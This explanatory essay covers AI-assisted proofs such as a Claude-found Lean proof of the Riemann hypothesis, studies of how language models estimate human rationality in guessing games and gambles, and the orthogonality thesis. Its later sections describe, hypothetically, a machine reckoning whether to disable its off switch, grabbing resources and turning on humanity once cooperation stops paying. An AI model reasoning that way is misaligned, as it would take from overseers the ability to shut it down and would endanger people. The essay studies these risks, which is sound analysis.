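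Some of the October papers are hard to read for ordinary reasons, such as bad writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried one on a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Bad writing doesn't put the ideas beyond human understanding, and other experts found them surprisingly familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned, but could see what the machine had done.

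The Riemann hypothesis gave a harder test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. One day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They had compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that human experts had already vetted, and had run the proof through several independent checkers. None of these checks required anyone to read the proof, which would take about 142 years at a minute per line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

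Alpöge admitted that he had a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited by the result but said that no human fully understood it yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

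On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The reader who would have needed 142 years for the original could finish this one in about 158 working days. Sernau had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and condensed it again. He also replaced some parts with new arguments. Much of the original was groundwork, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. No mathematician had read the short version through either when Sernau's team released it.

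Mathematicians did start to work out the ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core argument in 15 steps, and Bartosz Naskręcki prepared an exposition of 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The reading guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the strategy. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The proof first limits how far a sum over the primes can stray in one direction. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum past that limit, so there are none. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

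Anyone who has done some university mathematics can follow that outline, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), by a mathematician of 45 years' experience, describes mathematics as understanding why proofs work and extending them to new contexts. By that standard, people had only begun to understand the proof at the end of November. Their rate of progress suggests that they were slow rather than unable. A human may even have found a proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft, which mathematicians were still working through.

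One reason for caution is that the three AI models Rubinstein worked with contributed heavily to the long expositions, which nobody had fully reviewed. Lean checks only that every step is valid, so it can't confirm that an explanation has picked out the step that matters.

### What people can do that dogs can't

A trainer could wire a green light to come on whenever a proof checker accepts a proof, and teach a dog to bark at the light. The dog would reliably signal that a theorem had been proved without knowing anything about primes. If the proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who sees the light learns that the hypothesis is true, because she has the language to state it. She can also ask for an explanation and return to it the next week if she gets stuck.

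Written records help as well. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. Experts already know many of the proof's parts from their own libraries. The same article reports that AI helped Marcus du Sautoy settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. No tool has brought a dog closer to understanding algebra, so the comparison fails for mathematics on the evidence so far.

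However, that evidence comes from questions humans thought of. People chose the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model and formulated the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that set its own questions might work with concepts we have no words for. Perhaps we could learn those too, but answers to our own questions can't show whether we could.

The comparison with dogs may also hold because of how fast machines produce results. Leech and colleagues report that an average result in the October release took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. For 372 results, that comes to about 1,100 hours, excluding problems the model failed to solve. If an expert needed three months to understand each result, the whole set would take 93 years. Mathematicians could finish sooner by dividing the work, but a model that produced a similar batch every month would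 soon leave them far behind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the ideas in all 372 could use them to do new things. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to the machines. In that case people would live, as dogs do, among things that work for reasons they don't know, although a person could still spend three months learning why one of them works.

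## How current language models judge human reasoning

Researchers can't yet test how a superintelligent machine would judge people, but they can test current language models, which are much weaker judges. Users already ask these models to predict what other people will do, and any such prediction contains an estimate of how well people reason. Several researchers have used a number-guessing game to compare that estimate with what people did.

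### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33.3. Economists call random picking level 0 and a guess of 33.3 level 1. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and picks 22.2, a level-3 player picks 14.8, and a level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The numbers shrink towards 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium because if everyone picks 0, nobody gains by switching to another number.

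Against ordinary people, 0 is a poor guess. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that undergraduates averaged 36.73 in the first well-known experiment, published by the economist Rosemarie Nagel in 1995, and that none of them chose 0. In a group of 18 whose other members averaged 36.73, the best guess would be about 24. A good player therefore has to judge how far the others will reason. If she can do the reasoning herself, her guess shows what she expects of them, so a guess of 20 probably means she expects an average of about 30.

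### Humans, other AIs and "AI models like you"

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game. Each model played 50 times against each of three imaginary groups, for a total of 4,200 trials: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". In every trial, Kim asked the model to give its reasoning before its number.

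In 21 of the models, guesses were clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Kim took each model's median guess and then the median of those medians, which was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Twelve of the 21 had a median of 0 against other AIs, and the other nine had medians from 1 to 15. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0 against everyone.

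A model that guesses 20 treats people as doing more than one step of reasoning, since it would guess 33.3 if it treated them as picking numbers at random. The guess is also sensible, because it implies an average of 30, which is close to the average among students in real experiments.

The models were less accurate about one another. If all 28 had played one game together, each submitting its average guess against other AIs, the average would have been about 8.6 and the target about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 5.25, would have won. OpenAI's o1, which guessed 0 in every trial, would have lost. But the prompt didn't specify which AIs were playing. A guess of 0 would have been nearly right if the only opponents had been the twelve models with a median guess of 0.

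When the opponents were "like you", the 21 medians fell by a further 1.15 points on average. Twelve of the medians were already at 0 and could not fall further, so the game measures this difference poorly. Average guesses are a little more informative, and 20 of the 21 models had a lower average against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

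The last small drop has another explanation. Once a player learns that her opponents are just like her, she can expect them to choose the same number she does, even if she doesn't think highly of her own reasoning. She can then see that 0 is the only shared number nobody would want to change.

Kim describes the 21 models as "self-aware", which seems the wrong word. They qualified by guessing lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. Kim says the term refers to behaviour and not to conscious experience, but the behaviour is only telling opponents apart, which a model could do while knowing very little about itself. A two-line program that printed 20 if the prompt contained the word "humans" and 0 otherwise would pass Kim's test.

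It also isn't clear that a guess of 0 expresses a belief about AIs. The game is famous, and standard accounts give 0 as the answer for perfectly rational players and a number in the twenties or thirties for real people. A model could have learned to connect "AI" with the first answer and "humans" with the second without working out what either group would do.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the rule. If the target were two-thirds of the average, plus 10, the equilibrium would be 30, because two-thirds of 30 is 20 and adding 10 gives 30 again. A model that works out what rational opponents would do should guess 30, while one that repeats the familiar answer would guess 0. Kim used only one rule and one wording for each kind of opponent, and lists sensitivity to wording among the study's limitations.

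Kim also warns that models with such views might discount what people tell them. This is worth testing, but a model's guess in a game doesn't show how it will act towards a colleague, let alone how it would weigh lives by cognitive capacity.

### Whether the models expect too much of people

Alekseenko and colleagues compared models with human players from earlier experiments. For each of 16 versions of the game, they described the original players to five models and collected 50 answers from each model. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the models' average answers ranged from 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini, all well below the students' average of 36.73.

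HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the result as models playing "too smart" and losing because they expect people to be more logical than they are. However, a guess below the human average isn't necessarily too low, because the winning number is also below the average. It would be better to compare the models' guesses with the guess that would have done best against the people in the original experiment.

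The table shows this comparison for the four games with 18 players and a published human average. If the other 17 players' guesses average *m* and the target is a fraction *p* of the whole group's average, the best reply is 17*pm*/(18 − *p*), which equals the target once the player's own guess is included in the average.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Best reply | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
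|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 11 are below the best reply and nine are above it. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low in every game. The two GPT models guessed too high in three of the four games, as if they underestimated people's reasoning. They also guessed higher than the conference audience did. So these games don't show that models in general overestimate people's reasoning, although Llama 4 Maverick seems to.

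Alekseenko and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models play like people, and their results show that the models don't. They prompted each model to act as one of the group, with "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence" as its opponents. A model that followed this instruction well would have guessed about 37 in Nagel's two-thirds game, as the students did.

The models' guesses also varied sharply with which people they played. In one pair of games, the opponents had either high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 27.88 against the low scorers and 8.48 against the high scorers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 24.92 and 0.38. Gemini's average against the high scorers was about the same as most of Kim's models guessed against AIs, so at least in this game, some models predict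 much the same play from a clever person as from a machine.

### Predicting gambles for people and for a monkey

Gambling provides better evidence of overestimation. A gamble's expected value is what it would pay on average, so a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6. Plenty of people would still take a certain $5 instead.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 problems of this kind, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Even the predictions of Llama 3 8B, the smallest model tested, had a higher correlation than people's choices, at 0.57.

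Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at 0.28, well below the figure for real people. Asking the model to reason turned this apparent underestimate of human rationality into an overestimate, so GPT-4o has no single estimate of how rational people are. Reasoning also improved its predictions, raising their correlation with people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61.

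Liu and colleagues then varied the description of the person making the choice. For men and women of various ages, GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated with real human choices at 0.53 to 0.55. When the model was asked to predict a monkey's choices, its predictions correlated with real human choices at 0.63.

No monkey took part, so this doesn't show that people gamble like monkeys. GPT-4o's imaginary monkey was a very good gambler, whose choices correlated with expected value at 0.87, compared with about 0.97 for its imaginary men and women. The monkey's choices matched people's better because it made more mistakes, some of them in the same places as people. Purely random mistakes would have lowered the correlation with human choices. The monkey had only a small advantage over a prompt that gave no age or sex, since GPT-4o's predictions for just "a person" reached 0.61 on the full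 set of problems.

The prompt may have led the models to overestimate people. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which nearly gives the model the rule to apply. The prompt for the monkey was presumably similar, which would help explain why the monkey did so well.

The payment rule also complicates the human side of the comparison. According to the prompt, players received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, but a loss cost them nothing. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain, or toss a coin to win or lose $20. The coin toss has a lower expected value, $0, but its average bonus is $1, compared with 50 cents for the certain $5. A player who chose the coin toss would look irrational by the researchers' expected-value standard while earning more on average. Choices like this may explain some of the gap between people and that standard,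 but probably not all of it, because psychologists have found people departing from expected value in many other experiments.

People make a similar mistake about one another. Earlier research found that they infer what others like as if others choose almost perfectly rationally. In a second task, the models had to infer what someone liked from what that person had chosen. For instance, someone who takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other sweets probably likes black sweets more than someone who had only one bag to choose from. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking.

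Liu and colleagues suggest that the overestimate may come partly from training text, since editors remove mistakes and bad arguments from books and articles before publication. The researchers didn't ask people to make the same predictions about gambles, so it is uncertain whether the models overestimate human reasoning more than people do.

Kim's results and these are compatible, because models can rate people below machines and still rate them too highly. A driver may likewise think that other motorists are worse than he is and still be surprised by how few of them indicate. The evidence for the overestimate comes mostly from the gambles. In the guessing game, the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested erred in both directions.

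### What people expect of AI opponents

People also expect machines to reason further than other people do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students first played against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

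Eleven students guessed 0 against the AIs. Six explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate to share the prize, which is an odd reason to choose 0, because any shared number would have split it equally. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, similarly found that people overestimated AI when they competed against players with an AI advisor.

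The two models in the students' game, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. Claude explained its guess as a balance between the risks of going too high and too low. Any number below 50, including 0, wins against two guesses of 50, so the students who overestimated the models still won.

Practice may explain part of the six-point fall, since every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was also the first decision students made. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Still, the students' guesses moved in the same direction as those of Kim's models. The models may have learned from human writing the common idea that computers are logical and people aren't.

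### How far a prompt reveals an estimate

A guess reflects both what a player expects of others and how well the player can reason. The two-player version of the game separates these, because a guess of 0 can't lose against any opponent. Two-thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower number always wins. None of the five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested reliably found this strategy, and their average guesses against first-year economics students ranged from 18.66 to 25.96. Those guesses are therefore evidence about the models' reasoning rather than their opinion of students.

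The same problem affects comparisons between weak and strong models. In Nagel's two-thirds game, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) guessed an average of 53.00, and one with 405 billion guessed an average of 17.66. The small model probably couldn't work through the game, so its high guess doesn't imply a low opinion of people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, simulated players reached only reasoning levels 0 to 1, lower than people had reached in earlier experiments.

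Small changes in wording can also change the models' answers substantially. Alekseenko and colleagues replaced parts of their prompt with synonyms, adding no new information about the students, and ran the games again. In the same two-thirds game, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.24 to 33.52, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.86 to 7.46.

Some of the original descriptions also had strange effects. When the prompt described the opponents as feeling neither anger nor sadness, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed almost exactly 0, though being calm doesn't imply knowing game theory. When the opponents were described as sad, its guesses averaged 13.74, but only 1.50 after the rewording.

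The order of the guesses was more stable than their size. Under both wordings, four of the five models guessed higher against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test than against people with high scores. Prompts like these can therefore be reasonable evidence that a model expects more reasoning from one group than from another, but they are much weaker evidence of how much more, which a claim about proportion would need.

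A better method is to have models play against numbers that people chose. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with records from MobLab, a platform for economics games, and included several models from 2026. The best win rate was 17%, shared by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its games and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, so newer models weren't consistently better at anticipating people. A 17% win rate would be about half of chance in a group of three but three times chance in a group of 18, so the comparison between models is more useful than the figure itself. The win rates don't show whether the models guessed too high or too low.

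Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of models' predictions with the spread of people's real answers across nine tasks, including games, surveys and personality scores. The leading general-purpose models' predictions had 53% to 70% of the spread found among people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's average answers but had the narrowest spread, at 53%. Centaur, which researchers had trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%. So a model can be nearly right about the average person and still make people seem much more alike than they are. This error has little to do with how much more capable the model is than people, since Centaur largely avoids it but scores only 37.7% on economics contest questions, against 95.2% for Opus 5.

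## Whether intelligence fixes goals: the orthogonality thesis

The guessing games and gambles don't settle the last premise of the dog comparison, that a machine would treat humans according to its estimate of their intelligence. The usual argument against that premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves a final goal, as a commuter wants a train ticket. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), where nearly every point stands for a possible mind. One such mind would be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of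 Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include choosing sensible ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

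The thesis resembles an older view, held by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes the kettle has boiled will stay in her chair unless she wants tea. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about humans without gaining a new final goal.

Bostrom draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate, but he tries not to depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or high intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. A machine might also have a design so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still steer events towards a goal.

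### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent with some strange goal could exist. A stronger claim is that building such an agent would involve no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital's online reference page *Orthogonality Thesis* separates these two claims and illustrates them with paperclips. If someone offered us something extremely important in return for paperclips, we could plan how to make them, and we would remember to grow food in the meantime. The planning would be no harder for an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

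The third claim is that the machines people build are likely to have strange or harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the usual arguments don't establish this. They show at most that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. A possible pairing may still be very unlikely, just as shuffling a pack of cards could put it in perfect order but almost certainly won't.

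Even the weakest claim, if true, means that two machines could make the same estimate of us and treat us differently, so the treatment doesn't follow from the estimate. But we can't predict from it how any real machine would behave, because that depends on how people build it.

Bostrom notes that a goal can be possible without being easy to build into a machine. He thinks a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That view seemed natural when people pictured programmers writing goals by hand. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which easily produces a model that talks like a fairly considerate person. It isn't obvious how they would make one that cares only about the digits of pi.

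Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that even the weakest claim is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act on it. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and defends the thesis for the rest.

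### A planner with a replaceable goal

The simplest argument for the thesis is a design in which the goal is a separate part. The machine has a model of the world, which predicts where each plan would lead, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the machine wants it. The machine then picks the plan *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ over outcomes o of P(o | a) · U(o)

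Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* under plan *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. As an invented example, suppose such a machine controls a dam above an inhabited valley and assigns probability 1 to each of the following predictions.

| Plan | Electricity per year (GWh) | Villagers killed | Wild orchids left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley dry | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Move the village, then flood | 80 | 0 | 0 |
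| Flood at once | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The machine floods the valley at once if its utility is the amount of electricity, and leaves it dry if its utility is the number of orchids. If its utility is the electricity minus one point for each villager killed, leaving the valley dry scores 0, moving the village before flooding scores 80, and flooding at once scores −100, so it moves the village first. The machine makes the same predictions and plans equally well in all three cases.

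Armstrong regards the thesis as trivially true for machines of this kind, since a programmer could substitute any utility function. Neural networks and human brains have no separate utility function to replace, so he also gives arguments that don't depend on replacing one.

### Armstrong's arguments for other designs

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, will pursue any reward signal, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong imagines a similar agent that has some goal G and tries to design the best real-world machine for achieving it. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, whoever builds it. To deny the thesis, someone would have to name a goal for which both this designer and a rich human society with a million years to work on the problem must fail. It is very hard to believe that both must fail when the goal is making paperclips.

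Armstrong then asks what goals people could give an AI, assuming they can build one with human-level intelligence. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a particular person's brain would presumably have that person's goals. Threats widen the range of goals people will pursue. Someone with a gun to his head will solve equations or walk a stranger's dog, and will do it as cleverly as he does anything else. Armstrong proposes combining the roles of gunman and victim in one program. One part measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the other part for falling short. The second part has the intelligence and has survival as its goal, so the program as a whole pursues G.

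Armstrong's main argument about superhuman machines uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle about its options and pick the one that best serves G. The two together would be a superintelligence with goal G. He argues that if no such combination is possible, then nobody can build an oracle.

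This argument will persuade people who already accept that a superintelligence could answer any question. Someone who thinks every superintelligence becomes moral will expect the oracle to refuse or lie when asked how to wipe out a city. Armstrong finds it strange that only machines with approved goals could have a general skill at prediction. His objection seems right for a machine that only calculates consequences, since a weather model doesn't become less accurate when an army uses it to time an invasion. It is less clearly right for a machine that also decides what to say.

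Armstrong also asks how goals could converge as machines become more intelligent. A designer who wants paperclips will try to keep the machine's goal from drifting, and so will a machine that improves itself. Convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. If designers do lose control of the goals, he sees no reason why accidents should lead machines to a few goals rather than a great many.

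### Contempt, kindness and the machine's estimate

In the valley example, everything the machine believes about the villagers is part of its predictions. If it discovers that they are far less intelligent than it had assumed, it will change its forecast of what they might do, and perhaps expect fewer of them to find the emergency valve, but it will give their deaths the same utility as before.

A machine's accurate belief that humans are far less intelligent than it is therefore implies neither contempt nor kindness. Contempt would also require a goal, such as keeping lesser minds in their place, and kindness would require wanting them to do well. A vet and a man who runs dogfights may agree about how clever a terrier is but want different things for it.

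People often feel superior to those they think stupid, but a machine wouldn't necessarily do so. Evolution tends to give social animals motives such as group loyalty and concern for their reputation, so Bostrom would not be surprised to find these in an intelligent alien, but an artificial mind needn't have any of them.

People have looked to human history for evidence on whether intelligence and good goals are linked. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the orthogonality thesis, but Dung's own summary of the article begins with a case against it. Scott Aaronson points out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists some clever people who did terrible things, including Shirō Ishii, the Japanese army microbiologist whose unit carried out lethal experiments on prisoners. Neither Aaronson nor Armstrong took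 a random sample. Even if cleverer people do tend to be better people, that would be a correlation within one species, like the general factor in test scores, and machines might not share its causes.

### Why indifference could still do harm

A machine that doesn't care about people might harm them even if its goals don't involve them. The reason to think so is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

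The idea comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four aims that he expected in any efficient goal-directed system: to become more efficient, keep its goal from changing, gain resources and avoid destruction. Programmers don't need to add a survival instinct, because a machine must keep running to make further progress towards almost any goal.

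For example, suppose a machine will achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if people switch it off, and there is a 20% chance that they will. On average, it would achieve 80 units. If it could disable the switch by giving up 5 units, it would achieve 95. The calculation is the same whether the units are gigawatt-hours, orchids or digits of pi.

Now suppose an attempt to disable the switch might fail, and people would then certainly switch the machine off. With a 50% chance of success, the machine can expect only 47.5 units, so it does better to leave the switch alone. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 84%. A low estimate of human intelligence could affect how the machine treats people by changing its forecast of what they will do. If the machine thinks people won't notice the attempt, it will rate its chances higher. But a low estimate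 could also protect people, if the machine decides that they would never find the switch.

The second conflict is over resources. Bostrom writes that humans might be threats to such a machine, but "they certainly constitute physical resources", and so do their land and power stations. Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more resources. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check that the first check was right. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using extra resources had no downside for the machine, it would have no reason to stop. If it took over a valley for this purpose, humans and dogs would both lose the land.

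A machine like this might treat people very well for as long as it needed them. Bostrom warns that a machine whose goal was to calculate pi would cooperate only until it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour: the machine might find cooperation useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each one either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless someone designs for it.

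None of this means that every superintelligence would be dangerous. In the valley, the machine that loses a point for each death has a reason to protect the villagers, and a machine that wanted people to be able to switch it off would leave the switch alone. The term "power" is also vague. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but argues that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The orchid machine would prefer a seed bank to an oil field, while most other machines would prefer the oil field. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, since control over everything would include both the seed bank and the oil field.

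### Moral knowledge and moral motivation

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover that killing humans is wrong, and to stop. This expectation depends on three philosophical claims: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), the machine can learn them, and knowing them would move it to act on them (a form of moral internalism). Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but admits that, if it were, it would defeat most of his case for the orthogonality thesis.

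In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably smaller. Many internalists think that other desires can outweigh the moral motive, or that only psychologically normal people have it.

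Dung argues that even the strongest internalism doesn't rule out the dangerous machine. Imagine a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to behave well. An internalist would accept that he could exist, but would say that he doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong and merely uses the words as other people do. She would have to say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

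A machine that lacks real moral understanding could still count as superintelligent, because the usual definition requires it to outperform humans only in "virtually all" domains. Refusing to call it superintelligent because of that lack wouldn't make it any worse at engineering or persuasion.

A machine that did follow the moral truth might not spare us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that if morality required maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are poorly suited to that purpose, and dogs' brains presumably are too.

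### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use of the orthogonality thesis in arguments about human extinction. These arguments combine the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control with the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" has a different sense in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which only serves goals that someone else has set.

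Müller and Cannon use an army to illustrate the difference between pursuing a given goal and questioning it. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general also asks what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it is harmless because it processes only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of electricity supplies, opponents' minds and its own off switch. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would fail to recognize that some things matter more than winning at chess.

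Their general isn't quite the right example, because she gives up the battle, an instrumental goal, to serve a more important one, and never questions the war. The dangerous chess program does the same when it turns from the board to the power supply. It now takes more into account, but all of it still matters to the program only as a means of winning.

Häggström replies similarly. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but says it would need some standard for judging the result. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it led to more paperclips, and it rarely would. In one of the exceptions he describes, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The first machine changes its goal because doing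 so leads to more paperclips.

Humans sometimes change what they want most, and Müller and Cannon treat this as a mark of intelligence. Häggström attributes it to confusion about what we originally wanted. This seems too convenient, since someone who gives up revenge after years of thought needn't have been confused about wanting it. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. But his reply establishes that a machine could be general enough to be dangerous without being drawn towards ethics. Müller and Cannon would need to show that no such machine could be built, and the fact that humans reflect on their goals doesn't show that.

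### Goals that a machine has to learn

Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), is more hopeful, though he takes seriously Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence might dwarf our minds as ours dwarf a mouse's, with no special reason to share our values. Programmers probably can't write down a complex final goal in full, so the machine would have to learn it. Petersen argues that it would then have to reason about what its goals are and make them cohere. It would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, since its own future versions are already somewhat like other agents. Its reasoning might therefore come to include our goals.

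The second step is weaker, because a machine could recognise that the boundary between agents is blurred and still give no weight to anyone on the other side. The first step has held up. Developers train goals into models instead of writing them out, so the most capable systems of 2026 meet Petersen's condition. That makes his argument more relevant to which goals are likely than to which are possible.

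Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's related suggestion that sensitivity to a situation's moral features develops together with sensitivity to its other features. If so, developers might be unable to remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that Railton's point concerns moral ability, while the orthogonality thesis concerns motives. A confidence trickster, for instance, needs to know which promises his victim will take seriously, but he doesn't intend to keep them.

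*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. A dog's sense of smell and its interest in food did develop together. This is good evidence about evolved minds, but an engineer can copy the result of a process without repeating it. Customs officers already use dogs to find drugs, a purpose for which their sense of smell did not evolve.

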